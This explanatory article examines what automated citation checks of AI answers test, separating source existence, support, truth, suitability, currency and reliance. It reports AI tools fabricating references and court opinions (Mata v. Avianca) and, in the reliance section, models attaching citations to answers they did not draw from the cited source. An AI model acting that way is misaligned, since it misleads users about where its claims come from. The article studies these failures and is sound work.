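# What a citation check can and cannot show about an AI answer

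## What a citation check tests

Many AI systems search the web, a company's files or a document the user supplied, and then write an answer that cites what they found. This is called a grounded answer. ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's Gemini all produce grounded answers. The longest come from "deep research" agents, which combine material from hundreds of web pages into one report.

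A citation lets a reader look up the source. A program can also check many thousands of citations and mark each one pass or fail. Whether a high pass rate shows that the answers are reliable depends on what the program tested, and programs differ a good deal in what they test.

### How a grounded answer comes about

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search component finds passages in a collection of documents that seem relevant to a question. The system gives the question and these passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. A checker can later break the answer into claims, which are single checkable statements. The model attaches a citation to some or all of these claims, and the citation may be a link, a bibliographic reference, a quotation or a position in a document.

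Each step can fail. The search may miss the best document, or return a passage without the sentence that qualifies it. The model may write more than the passage supports. It may also write the answer it would have given without the search, then pick a passage to cite. The citation looks the same in all these cases.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, illustrates the steps with a small example. A developer supplies a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and asks what color the grass and the sky are. Software splits the document into sentences, the smallest unit a citation can point to. The model receives the sentences with the question and returns its answer in pieces, and the piece about the grass includes a pointer to the first sentence. The example involves no search because the developer has already chosen the document.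 Simon Willison, a software developer, points out on his blog that anyone who uses the feature on a larger collection still has to build most of the retrieval.

### Seven questions about one citation

Suppose a van driver asks an assistant how much headroom the Mill Lane railway bridge has. (The bridge and its county are invented.) The assistant searches, finds the county's register of bridges, and answers that the headroom is 3.2 metres. The citation links to the register and quotes it: "Headroom 3.2 m at the lowest point." A reader can ask seven questions about this citation, and here the answer to each is yes.

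1. Does the source exist? The link opens, and the county does keep such a register.
2. Does the source contain the quoted words? They stand in the entry for Mill Lane, letter for letter. A citation that passes on both existence and wording has provenance: the cited source exists and contains the words or passage attributed to it.
3. Does the source support the claim? Support means that the cited source, read in context, backs the claim. The entry is about the right bridge, it gives the lowest point and not the top of the arch, and no note elsewhere in the register withdraws it. Researchers also call this attribution and have given it a formal definition. Many tests of it rest on entailment, a relation between texts in which a reader who accepts the first must accept the second.
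4. Is the claim right? Correctness is truth about the world at the time of the question, whatever the source says. Someone who stands under the bridge with a measuring staff today gets 3.2 metres.
5. Is the source suitable? Source suitability means that the source is of a kind fit to settle the question. The county surveys its bridges and puts up the height signs, so its register is the place to look.
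6. Does the source still hold? The survey dates from 2014, but nobody has resurfaced the road since, and the figure stands. This is source currency, and an old document can have it.
7. Did the model rely on the source? Reliance means that the model used the cited source in producing the claim. When a tester gives the assistant a doctored register that says 3.4 metres, the assistant answers 3.4.

Correctness and currency overlap. If a road crew had raised the surface by ten centimetres last month, the claim would be wrong and the register out of date. It is still useful to distinguish them, because the remedy for an outdated source is a newer edition, while the remedy for a source that was wrong from the start is a different source.

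The seven also need different evidence. A program can check provenance using only the citation and the source, without understanding either. To check support, a person or a verifier (a program or model that judges whether a passage supports a claim) has to read the source. Nobody can settle correctness, suitability or currency from the cited page alone; somebody has to measure the bridge, know what the county is responsible for, or find out about the roadworks. Reliance depends on how the model produced its answer, so two answers with identical text and citations can differ in reliance.

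### How programs check provenance

The most basic check fetches the link. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses this check as the first stage of a larger test of AI research reports. A program requests each cited address and scores it 1 if readable content comes back, or 0 if the result is an error code, a timeout or a refusal. A zero can therefore mean that the address was invented, but also that the page is behind a paywall or was taken down after the agent read it. A link can also score 1 without leading to the cited article, for example if it goes to the newspaper's front page.

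Checking a reference to a journal article or a court case involves looking up its metadata, meaning the title, authors, year and identifying number. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues automated this lookup for an audit in *The Lancet*. Their program took the identifier in each reference, pulled the matching record from the databases PubMed and Crossref, and scored how closely the record's title and other details matched what the citing paper claimed. Poor matches went through a series of filters and then a wider search that included OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The program recorded an error in the reference if the work turned up under another identifier, and a fabrication if it turned up nowhere. The filters were needed because a strict comparison would flag every shortened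 title. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the team used AI to tell formatting differences from inventions.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a similar tool for lawyers, which the non-profit Free Law Project runs on its CourtListener site. The tool matches citations against a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. Hicks notes that it establishes that a case exists, but determining whether the case supports the point "still takes a careful read."

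To check a quotation, a program searches for it in the text of the source. An exact comparison fails too often over trivial differences, such as curly quotation marks in one copy and straight ones in the other, or a word that a PDF has broken across two lines. So the program first converts both texts to lower case, deletes the punctuation and reduces each run of spaces to one, then checks whether the quotation appears in the source. This turns the bridge register's "headroom 3.2 m at the lowest point" into "headroom 32 m at the lowest point", so an answer that quoted the headroom as 32 m would pass. A more careful program keeps any punctuation mark between two digits. Very short quotations can also match the wrong text, since "3.2 m" on its own may appear in the entries for a dozen other bridges.

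The comparison is unnecessary if the model doesn't write the quotation itself. Willison credits Matt Yeung with a pattern called Deterministic Quoting, in which the system copies quoted passages from the source so that the model cannot alter them. Anthropic's feature works on this principle. The model outputs a reference in a fixed format, and software converts it into a location and retrieves the text there. For plain text, the location is a start and end character position, counted from zero, and the range excludes the end position. In the two-sentence document, "The grass is green." and the space after it run from 0 to 20, and "The sky is blue." runs from 20 to 36. Anyone who has the document can check the passage by extracting those characters. For a PDF, the citation gives only page numbers, and a scan without extractable text cannot be cited.

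The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* said that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents" because software extracts the cited text. The November 2026 version no longer has that sentence. It says instead that citations return the exact passages that support each claim, which is a statement about support and comes with no guarantee. Anthropic now advises developers who extract data field by field to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface does not ensure either.

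Even as it stood in May, the guarantee covered only the pointer. A pointer to characters 20 to 36 is valid whether the claim beside it is that the sky is blue or that the grass is blue. In the documentation's example, the developer passes the model the two sentences along with a note that reads "This is a trustworthy document," which is just a label somebody typed in. Anthropic recommends the same field for storing a document's metadata. The model can read that field but cannot cite it, so a date or notice of withdrawal stored there will never appear in a citation.

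### What these checks catch

In *Fabricated citations*, a research letter published on 7 May 2026, Topaz and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP reports that of the 97.1 million references that the program could check, 4,046 named a work that does not exist, or about one in 24,000. These references appeared in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. In one paper on a urological operation, 60% of the 30 references checked were fabricated, yet each of the fabricated ones fitted the narrow subject, carried the names of real urologists and had a plausible recent date. A reviewer would have to look up references like these to discover that they are fabricated.

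The count could be too high or too low. The authors put their system's precision at 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven would be a false alarm. Practical Neurology notes that they did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that the system finds. HealthDay (2026) adds that 23% of the references had no PubMed identifier and were excluded at the start. Any invented references among them were not counted, so the true number is probably higher. The letter could not establish the cause, and it names paper mills and deliberate misconduct as well as careless use of AI. But Topaz told CBS News, for *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI tool he was using to polish one of his own papers had inserted a fake reference, which got past several rounds of review before an editor noticed it.

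People signed these papers, and nobody knows how many of the fabrications came from a tool with access to documents. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports an early test of systems that do search, run by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The testers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked eight AI search tools for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. Overall, the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

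These errors require different checks. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, which a program that only fetches links would have caught. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Where such a link led to a real page, only searching the page's text for the excerpt would have revealed the mistake. Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's homepage, which also loads without an error.

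The testers ran each query only once and acknowledge that their task may not resemble ordinary use. The tools of early 2025 are also long out of date. Dead links seem to have become rarer: in the 2026 test by Onweller and colleagues, every model from the three large companies had working links more than 94% of the time, though on a different task. Other faults lasted longer. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a European Broadcasting Union report from late 2025 in which 31% of AI assistants' answers about the news had sourcing problems, including incorrect information credited to a named news outlet.

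The most finely categorized record comes from court cases. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. Its four main categories closely match four of the seven questions. The table pairs each category with what would catch that fault, following Hicks for all but false quotes.

| Charlotin's category | Question that gets a no | What catches it |
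|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Does the source exist? | A lookup in a case database |
| False quotes | Does it contain the quoted words? | A string match against the opinion |
| Misrepresented | Does it support the claim? | A careful reading of the case |
| Outdated advice | Does it still hold? | A citator, a service that tracks which cases later courts have overturned |

The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and took the figures from Charlotin's page. According to Hicks in November, more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, and most of the rest involve people who represented themselves. Although the running total can only go up, Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of new cases worldwide fell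 in both the second and third quarters of the year. The figures don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the filings in which no one noticed a problem.

The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that one of them had researched with ChatGPT. Charlotin counts ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations in the case. When the court asked about the missing cases, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Checking that a source exists is useful only if the checker gets the source from somewhere other than the system being tested.

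The only count of error types across cases comes from a vendor, LawDistrict. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresentations of real cases and 20% false quotations. If those figures are roughly right, a lookup that only confirms that a case exists would have missed nearly half of the errors. The true share may well be larger, because a judge's clerk notices a nonexistent case more easily than a misread one.

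### A yes to one question and a no to the next

Some filings Charlotin lists fail only one part of a citation check. In *Fahey v. Wally's Las Vegas*, from January 2026, Charlotin records five false quotations from real cases, which did not contain the quoted words.

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models on research questions and scored every citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether the page backed the specific claim. They call the last score "Fact Check" and speak of factual accuracy, but it compares the claim only with the cited page, so it measures support rather than accuracy. The results show a gap between provenance and support. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but the cited pages supported only 48% of the claims. Across the large companies' models, support ranged from 39% to 77%.

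Some of that shortfall may come from the scoring. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and it counted doubtful cases as failures. A language model did the judging, and its reliability is a separate question. But the researchers also varied how much searching two of the models could do, from 2 tool calls to 150. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. These drops are harder to attribute to strict scoring, because each model is compared with itself. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout, so checking only the links would not have revealed the drops.

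Small changes to the bridge example cover the remaining pairs. The register's entry may fully support the claim but be wrong because the surveyor misread the measuring staff. The claim may be correct but the source unsuitable, if the assistant cites a drivers' forum post whose author happened to have the right figure. The county's register is a suitable source, but its figure may be out of date if a road crew has worked there since the survey. And the register may still be accurate to the centimetre even if the model learned the figure in training and added the link afterwards, without using the register.

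## Four views of what a passing check shows

A checker that passes a citation has settled only some of these seven questions, and people disagree about which ones a pass should settle. Some researchers want a check to test only whether the source supports the claim. A developer who has chosen and reviewed every document in a collection can argue that a claim supported by one of those documents is also correct. Other researchers won't judge a citation without also judging the quality of its source. Still others hold that a citation is misleading unless the model used the source it names.

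### Support is the right target, and truth is a separate matter

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google Research, gives the formal definition of support. It defines a property called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. The test is whether a reader would accept the claim with "according to" and the name of the source in front of it.

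In the formal version, *s* is a claim, *t* is a time, and *K* is a corpus, such as a set of web pages. Along with *s*, the system supplies *P*, a set of parts of *K*, which might be pointers to particular paragraphs. The pair (*s*, *t*) is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer, who interprets *s* relative to *t*, would affirm with a chosen level of confidence:

> "According to *P*, *s*."

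The generic hearer is an idealized person who knows the language and the time but has no other information about the speaker. The level of confidence is left open, so a hospital could set it higher than a quiz app would.

Their main example is the claim "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The time is noon on 21 December 2021, the corpus is Wikipedia, and *P* is one paragraph that gives Harrison's dates as 25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001 and the release date of his debut solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968, but doesn't give his age. The hearer has to subtract 1943 from 1968, notice that a February birthday falls before November, and take "his debut solo album" to mean Harrison's. They think a hearer can reasonably do all this, so the claim is attributable to the paragraph, but they list it among the cases that annotators may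 find hard. In another such case, running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support a total of 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings* only if the hearer already knows which three films make up the trilogy.

The time *t* is needed for claims like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago," which the paragraph supports for someone speaking in 2021 but not for someone speaking in 2010. It fixes what the claim means but doesn't test whether the source is still correct. For example, "According to the register, the headroom at Mill Lane is 3.2 metres" is still a fair statement after a road crew has raised the surface and reduced the actual headroom.

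In a conversation, the system may answer only "he was 25 years old." To handle this, Rashkin and colleagues borrow the linguistic term *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning the sentence had in its context but can be understood without it. Here the explicature is the full sentence about Harrison and the album. The full definition then has four conditions:

- The system supplies *P* along with the sentence.
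- The sentence is interpretable in its context.
- Its explicature is a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is known.
- The explicature is attributable to *P*.

A question cannot meet the third condition. In the experiments, annotators first judged whether they understood an answer without seeing the source, because a reader who has the source tends to fill the gaps in a vague answer. They then judged whether the source supported the answer. They were told to fail any answer that left out important context or changed even slight details.

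A true claim can fail this test. One reference answer in their data describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a show tune from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The supplied passage about Liverpool Football Club names the musical but not the year, so annotators failed the answer even though 1945 is right. An error in the source can also let a false claim pass. If a misprint in the Harrison paragraph gave his birth year as 1934, "34 years old" would be attributable to it and "25 years old" would not.

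Rashkin and colleagues avoid what they call absolute judgments of factuality, and say that evaluating factuality would take other measures, such as source quality, alongside AIS. They treat the source as a reference work and leave the system's builder to choose trustworthy sources. They describe checking against a known source as "necessary but not sufficient" for good output.

Scoring support separately from truth has several advantages. An annotator can judge support with little more than the claim and the passage, whereas judging truth could take a day of research for each claim. Separate scores also help locate faults. If an answer is wrong but well supported, the developer needs better documents; if it is unsupported, the fault lies with the model. When experts disagree, a checker can report that a source supports a claim without taking a side.

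Wikipedia's verifiability policy made a similar separation for human editors long before grounded answers existed. Wikipedia's *Verifiability/2012 RfC* (2012), a page from a public consultation on the policy, contains the well-known earlier wording, in which the threshold for inclusion is "verifiability, not truth." By April 2024 that phrase survived only in a footnote about the policy's history, but the main text still required editors to find a reliable published source even for something they were sure was true. The source must directly support the material, which means it contains the information explicitly. If reliable sources disagree, editors present each side according to its weight.

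Wikipedia's "Wikipedia is wrong" essay acknowledges that the encyclopedia will be wrong whenever its sources are. Its "Verifiable but not false" essay rejects the conclusion that editors do not care about truth, and discusses ways to keep known falsehoods out. Neither essay is official policy.

Wikipedia is only a partial precedent for AIS, though, because its policy separates support from truth but not from source quality. It excludes most blogs and forum posts, treats newspapers as unreliable for medical claims, and requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims. A forum post that supported a claim word for word could pass the AIS test and still be unusable as a source on Wikipedia.

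Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a benchmark that separates the two more strictly. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish whether an answer is true to a given document from whether it is true of the world, and measure only whether it is true to the document. They take their notion of full grounding from Rashkin and colleagues. The benchmark has 1,719 examples, according to Google DeepMind's announcement (2024). Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents come from fields such as finance, medicine and law.

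The models under test do not have to cite anything. Three other language models judge the whole response against the document, and a single unsupported informative claim is enough to fail it. The judges also fail responses that evade the request. If a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind power, a response that says only that it is clean but has some challenges will fail.

Jacovi and colleagues state that a model must not bring in outside knowledge, even if that knowledge conflicts with the document. A model that silently corrected an error in the document would therefore lose credit. This makes sense if the user wants to know what the document says, as a lawyer does when summarizing the other side's contract, but it seems perverse if the aim is true answers.

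*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) later revised the judges and placed the benchmark beside three others, including one in which models answer factual questions from memory. Separate scores are useful to a buyer because models with similar grounding scores can differ widely in how well they answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, two Google models of that year, scored 69.9% and 69.0% on grounding, but 30.7% and 76.4% from memory.

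Scores like these are easy to misread. Jacovi and colleagues write that the benchmark measures whether text is accurate "with respect to given context." Google DeepMind's description on the benchmark's website in April 2026 used the phrase "factually accurate responses grounded in provided long-form documents," which a hurried reader could take to mean that the responses are true.

### On a vetted collection, support can stand in for correctness

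Developers in law, medicine and business often have an advantage over people who search the open web, because they choose the documents. A hospital can restrict an assistant to its treatment guidelines, a law firm to statutes and reported decisions, and an employer to the staff handbook. Rashkin and colleagues allow for this when they say that a system may select its sources for trustworthiness. The developers go further and argue that, once the sources are good enough, checking whether they support an answer also checks whether the answer is correct.

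The reasoning is simple. If a passage is true and a claim follows from it, the claim is true. So a claim that passes the check can be false only if the passage does not really support it, or if the passage is itself wrong or out of date. Let *u* be the probability, among claims that pass, that the checker was mistaken about support. Let *w* be the probability that the cited passage is wrong or outdated. Then:

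> P(claim is false, given that it passed) ≤ *u* + *w*

The bound holds whether or not the two faults tend to occur together. Suppose, using invented figures, that the checker is mistaken about 3% of the claims it passes and that 1% of the passages they cite are wrong or outdated. Then at most 4% of the passing claims are false. The developer can reduce *u* with a stricter checker and *w* by reviewing the documents. Specialists could never read every answer, but when they correct a guideline once, the correction applies to every later answer that cites it.

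The argument is strongest where the document itself makes the claim true. An employee is entitled to 25 days of leave because the current handbook grants 25 days, so unless a law or contract overrides the handbook, there is nothing else to check. Much of what people ask a company's internal assistant is like this. The county's register, by contrast, can be wrong because it only records the headroom between the road and the arch.

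For *u* + *w* to be small, several conditions have to hold.

Somebody competent has to review the documents. The relevant error rate, *w*, is the rate among the passages the system cites, not among all the documents it holds. If one page in a thousand is outdated but the system cites it for a fifth of its answers, *w* is around 20%, not 0.1%.

Somebody also has to maintain the collection. When a rule changes, they must remove the old version from both the collection and the search index. Where old versions have to stay, as they do in law, the system must identify which version was in force on the date the user is asking about.

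The cited document has to apply to the case. An assistant can exactly quote a correct, current dosing guideline for adults to the parent of a small child. A checker given only the claim "the dose is 500 mg" and the line in the guideline will pass it. The checker also needs the parent's question to catch the error.

When the collection does not contain the answer, the system has to decline to answer. If it instead uses what the model learned in training, the bound no longer covers the result, and a check of only the cited claims will miss the problem.

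Even if all this holds, the bound applies to each claim separately. If an answer has 20 claims, each with an independent 4% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The bound also doesn't account for omissions. An answer can contain only true claims and still leave out the exception that matters to the person asking.

This view therefore holds only under certain conditions, most of which a developer can test. The checker's accuracy is harder to test. Vetted collections are most attractive for legal and medical documents, but these are complex enough that judging whether they support a claim can require expertise.

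### A citation must be judged together with its source

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) start with two answers to the same medical question, one citing a government health agency and the other a personal wellness blog. The answers may look identical, and each may reflect its source faithfully, but a patient should trust only one of the sources. They use the
paper's title as a name for the general problem of a system citing real, accessible pages and still misleading people. In their dataset, CITETRACE, they rated 27.1% of citations as coming from an unsuitable kind of source.

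Giving each website a permanent rating can't fix this, they argue, because a source's suitability depends on the question. A personal blog may be fine for everyday cooking but unacceptable for medicine. The purpose of a page matters too. An answer to a factual question may quote a manufacturer's sales page accurately, but the manufacturer wrote that page to sell something. A source can pass separate tests of support and general quality and still be the wrong kind of source for the question, so the question, source and claim need to be judged together.

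This is an objection to leaving source quality to other measures. Rashkin and colleagues can reply that they asked for such measures. But users see only a link beside a sentence, without the other scores, and Seo and colleagues note that users rarely open the link. The link still looks reassuring even if someone checked only whether the source supports the sentence and nobody judged the source's quality.

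Seo and colleagues score suitability, purpose and support. They do not score truth or currency, but their argument extends to both. A suitable source such as the bridge register can still be wrong or out of date. If a pass is supposed to mean that the driver can safely proceed, suitability is only a proxy for what the driver needs to know.

To test fully whether a claim is true, a checker would already need to have the right answer, and a system that had it would hardly need the citation. A checker can still run partial tests. It can look for a newer edition, a correction or a retraction, and it can compare the source with others of equal standing, much as Wikipedia's editors do for exceptional claims.

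Someone who wants support tested alone would object to a checker rejecting a well-supported claim based on its own uncited knowledge. A single combined grade would also hide whether the fault lay in the source or in how the answer interpreted it. Both worries are reasonable, but they are only reasons to keep the results separate. A developer could still run all the checks and publish support, suitability and currency side by side. Rashkin and colleagues would probably agree with Seo and colleagues on this. The remaining dispute is whether a support score published on its own should count as evidence that a system's answers can be trusted.

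### A citation should show what the model relied on

The first three views concern the claim, the source and the world. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) also consider the process that produced the claim. They point out that a dictionary definition of "attribute" is to explain something by indicating a cause. On this reading, a citation explains where an answer came from, and it can be false even if the source contains exactly the same claim.

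They define a faithful citation formally. Let *A* be the set of documents that the system retrieved, *s* a statement in the answer, and *a* the document cited for it. The citation is faithful if:

- *a* belongs to *A*;
- *a* supports *s*; and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

They call the second condition "correctness," meaning that the cited document supports the claim, not that the claim is true. They note that a correct citation can point to a document containing false information. A faithful citation requires both this support and that the model relied on the document.

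Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's night-life. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may instead produce the answer from its training and then search for a document that matches. This is post-rationalization, attaching a citation to a claim the model would have made without that source. The model may then cite the first document, which gives the same output as the faithful case, or it may cite the night-life document just because the word "Berlin" appears in it. A support check catches only the night-life citation.

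In an earlier sanity check, Rashkin and colleagues had two models answer questions without seeing the source document. Annotators judged that the document supported 22% and 25% of the answers they could interpret, even though the models could not have relied on it.

In some systems, the answer cannot rely on the documents it cites, because the model writes the answer first and a separate step then searches for supporting documents. Wallat and colleagues call this generate-then-retrieve. A model that writes the answer and its citations together, with the documents in its input, may use them but is not guaranteed to. In one of Wallat and colleagues' experiments, on a single model, up to 57% of citations appeared to be post-rationalized, meaning the model cited a document to support an answer it already had. The researchers think a model that answers from memory should say so or leave the citation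 out.

The output alone cannot show whether a system's citations are faithful, so they propose tests that change the input. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or use other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too. They offer these tests only as necessary conditions, so a system may pass both and still be unfaithful.

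Wallat and colleagues use law and medicine to explain why it matters whether the model used a source, even when that source supports the claim. Documents in these fields are complex, a simple check of support may be unreliable, and readers want to know that the model worked from the document rather than matching a few of its words to a prior belief. The difference also matters when a source changes. A hospital that updates a guideline expects the answers to follow, but if the model was answering from memory, it will cite the new guideline and still give the old answer.

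People also look for sources to support things they already remember. A historian who remembers a date and then finds a book to cite for it has done nothing wrong. Wikipedia's policy allows this too, since an editor meets it by citing a reliable source that directly supports the material, however the editor learned the fact. A defender of AIS could say that a citation offers evidence for a claim without showing where the claim came from. But the historian reads the page before citing it and would change the date if the book disagreed. Whether a model does the equivalent has to be tested.

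Wallat and colleagues also ask for citations to be appropriate and comprehensive. In one of their examples, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice," but none to "three months," the part that answers the question. The average score across the citations could be excellent even though the one important claim has no source.

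### Where the views part

Everyone in this debate wants the source to support the claim in context, but they disagree about how much context a checker has to read. Under AIS, the system picks *P*, which may be a single paragraph. If a note elsewhere in the document withdraws that paragraph, a hearer who sees only *P* will affirm the claim in good faith. This matters most to a developer with a vetted collection, because specialists approve whole documents while the system cites pieces of them. An entirely correct guideline can still contain sentences that mislead when read alone. Experiments are needed to find out how often accurate quotations mislead in this way and how much of the document a checker must read to notice.

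The reliability of support judgments affects all four positions to different degrees. The generic hearer is hypothetical, so in practice annotators or language models take that role. Someone who uses AIS to compare two models may still rank them correctly if the checker errs at the same rate on both. But when a developer treats a pass as a sign of correctness, every unsupported claim that passes may be a false statement to a patient or a client. Jacovi and colleagues tested their three judges on responses that people had already labelled, and each judge, with its best prompt, passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that were not grounded. Those judges were models from 2024, and Cheng and colleagues have since improved the judging.

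The views disagree about whether the source itself must be correct, partly because they define a passing check differently. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the source's correctness out of AIS, so evidence of wrong sources could not refute them, though it could show that a high AIS score is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. A developer with a vetted collection has to know how often reviewed documents are wrong. Seo and colleagues need suitability to predict something that matters to users. Whether it does is also an open question, since an official page can be mistaken and a hobbyist can be right.

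Currency is a separate problem because a source can go out of date without anyone making a mistake. When a rule changes, the source's text stays the same, so a checker that compares the claim with that text will keep passing the claim. The developer's bound then depends on how quickly somebody notices the change, and on whether a system that holds both the old and the new version uses the right one.

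The disagreement about reliance is over whether it makes a practical difference. A reader could reasonably ignore how the model produced its answer if post-rationalized citations were as accurate as faithful ones and answers changed whenever their sources did. But if post-rationalized citations are less accurate, or hide the fact that an answer no longer changes with its sources, then a support check misses a fault that matters even to people who care only about correctness. Researchers have to measure reliance separately from support to find out which is the case.

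## When an accurate quotation does not support the claim

Suppose the entry for Mill Lane in the county's register of bridges read like this:

> The headroom at Mill Lane is 3.2 metres. The county withdraws this figure, because the surveyor measured the wrong bridge.

An assistant tells a driver that the headroom at Mill Lane is 3.2 metres, cites the register and quotes the first sentence of the entry. The quotation is exact, so it passes a string match. It also entails the claim, because the two are the same statement. But according to the next sentence in the entry, the county no longer endorses the figure, so the register does not support the claim even though the quotation came from it.

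### Why added text can take support away

A set of sentences logically entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which all the sentences are true. Let *p* be the first sentence of the entry, *q* the second and *c* the claim. Every situation that makes both *p* and *q* true also makes *p* true, and *c* is true in all of those. So:

> If *p* entails *c*, then *p* and *q* together entail *c*, whatever *q* is.

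No added sentence can undo an entailment, a property logicians call monotonicity. This holds even for a flat denial, such as "The headroom at Mill Lane is not 3.2 metres." No situation makes both *p* and its denial true, so the condition for entailment holds trivially, and the pair entails every claim, including *c* and its opposite.

"According to the register" behaves differently, because people who read an entry work out which statements its author still stands behind at the end, rather than accepting each sentence as a separate premise. For a document *D*, *A*(*D*) is the set of those statements. If *D* is just the first sentence of the entry, *A*(*D*) contains the figure of 3.2 metres. Adding the second sentence puts the withdrawal into *A*(*D*) and takes the figure out. Adding text to a document can therefore remove a statement that its author had vouched for.

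A document *D* supports a claim if the claim logically follows from *A*(*D*), the set of statements *D* asserts. The error in the Mill Lane citation comes before that inference, in assuming that *D* asserts every sentence it contains.

Later text can show that a document does not assert a statement as quoted, even without retracting it. "This applies only to the eastbound lane" restricts the figure to one lane. "That, at least, is what the haulage company told the inquiry" attributes the figure to the company, which the county may not believe. Earlier text can have the same effect, such as the heading "Entries deleted from the register".

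The "according to" in the AIS test therefore handles a withdrawal correctly, as long as *P* includes the withdrawal. A test based on entailment may miss the withdrawal even when it is given the full text. If a verifier compares the claim with each sentence separately and keeps the best score, it will pass the Mill Lane citation, because the first sentence of the register alone gets a perfect score.

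### Other accurate quotations that mislead

In *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), the communication scholar Matthew McGlone uses the word "contextomy" for quoting someone out of context in a way that distorts what they meant. The clearest case is a quotation that omits the sentence in which the author withdraws the claim. In other cases, the author never held the view, or held it about something else.

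Reported speech is probably the most common reason an accurate quotation fails to support a claim. If a newspaper writes, "The owners say that the dam is safe," the article supports only the claim that the owners said so. An AI answer that quotes just "the dam is safe" matches the article's text but presents the owners' opinion as the newspaper's finding.

An accurate quotation from a court case can misrepresent the ruling if it comes from a dissent. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Justice Holmes wrote in a dissent, published in the same report, that a constitution is not intended to embody a particular economic theory. If a brief quotes that sentence as the Court's view, a check that looks up the case and searches for the words will find both, even though the majority decided the other way.

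Several examples come from GopherCite, a DeepMind question-answering system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). It answered each question with a short claim and one exact quotation from a web page. Asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, it correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the ten-percent myth. The quotation includes the words "we needed only 10 percent of our brain", but they follow an "if", and the author argues that this can't be right because most brain injuries would then have no noticeable consequences. If a system quoted only those eight words to support the myth, the quotation would match the source exactly, even though the author states that view in order to refute it.

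An answer can also omit a qualifier that appears in its source. Someone asked GopherCite whether microwave ovens destroy a gigantic amount of nutrients. It answered no, and added that preparing food in a microwave might help it retain nutrients. The page it quoted restricts this to "some cases". Human raters were shown those words and still marked the answer as supported. The harm is slight here, because the answer kept the word "might". It is greater if a handbook lets employees carry over unused leave "with their manager's approval" and an assistant omits that condition.

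Fiction and advertising are harder to detect, because the quoted sentence may not show that it comes from either. GopherCite said that firemen burn down houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a description of the fireman in Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*. It also said that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, citing a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked both answers as supported, but they rejected a palm-reading claim that GopherCite had taken from a joke article, which said that anyone with a short heart line is "a heartless pig".

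Finally, a passage can be true and sincerely meant but be about a different case from the claim. A trial in men over 60 doesn't support a claim about all adults, and a passage about Nevada's minimum wage doesn't support a claim about California's.

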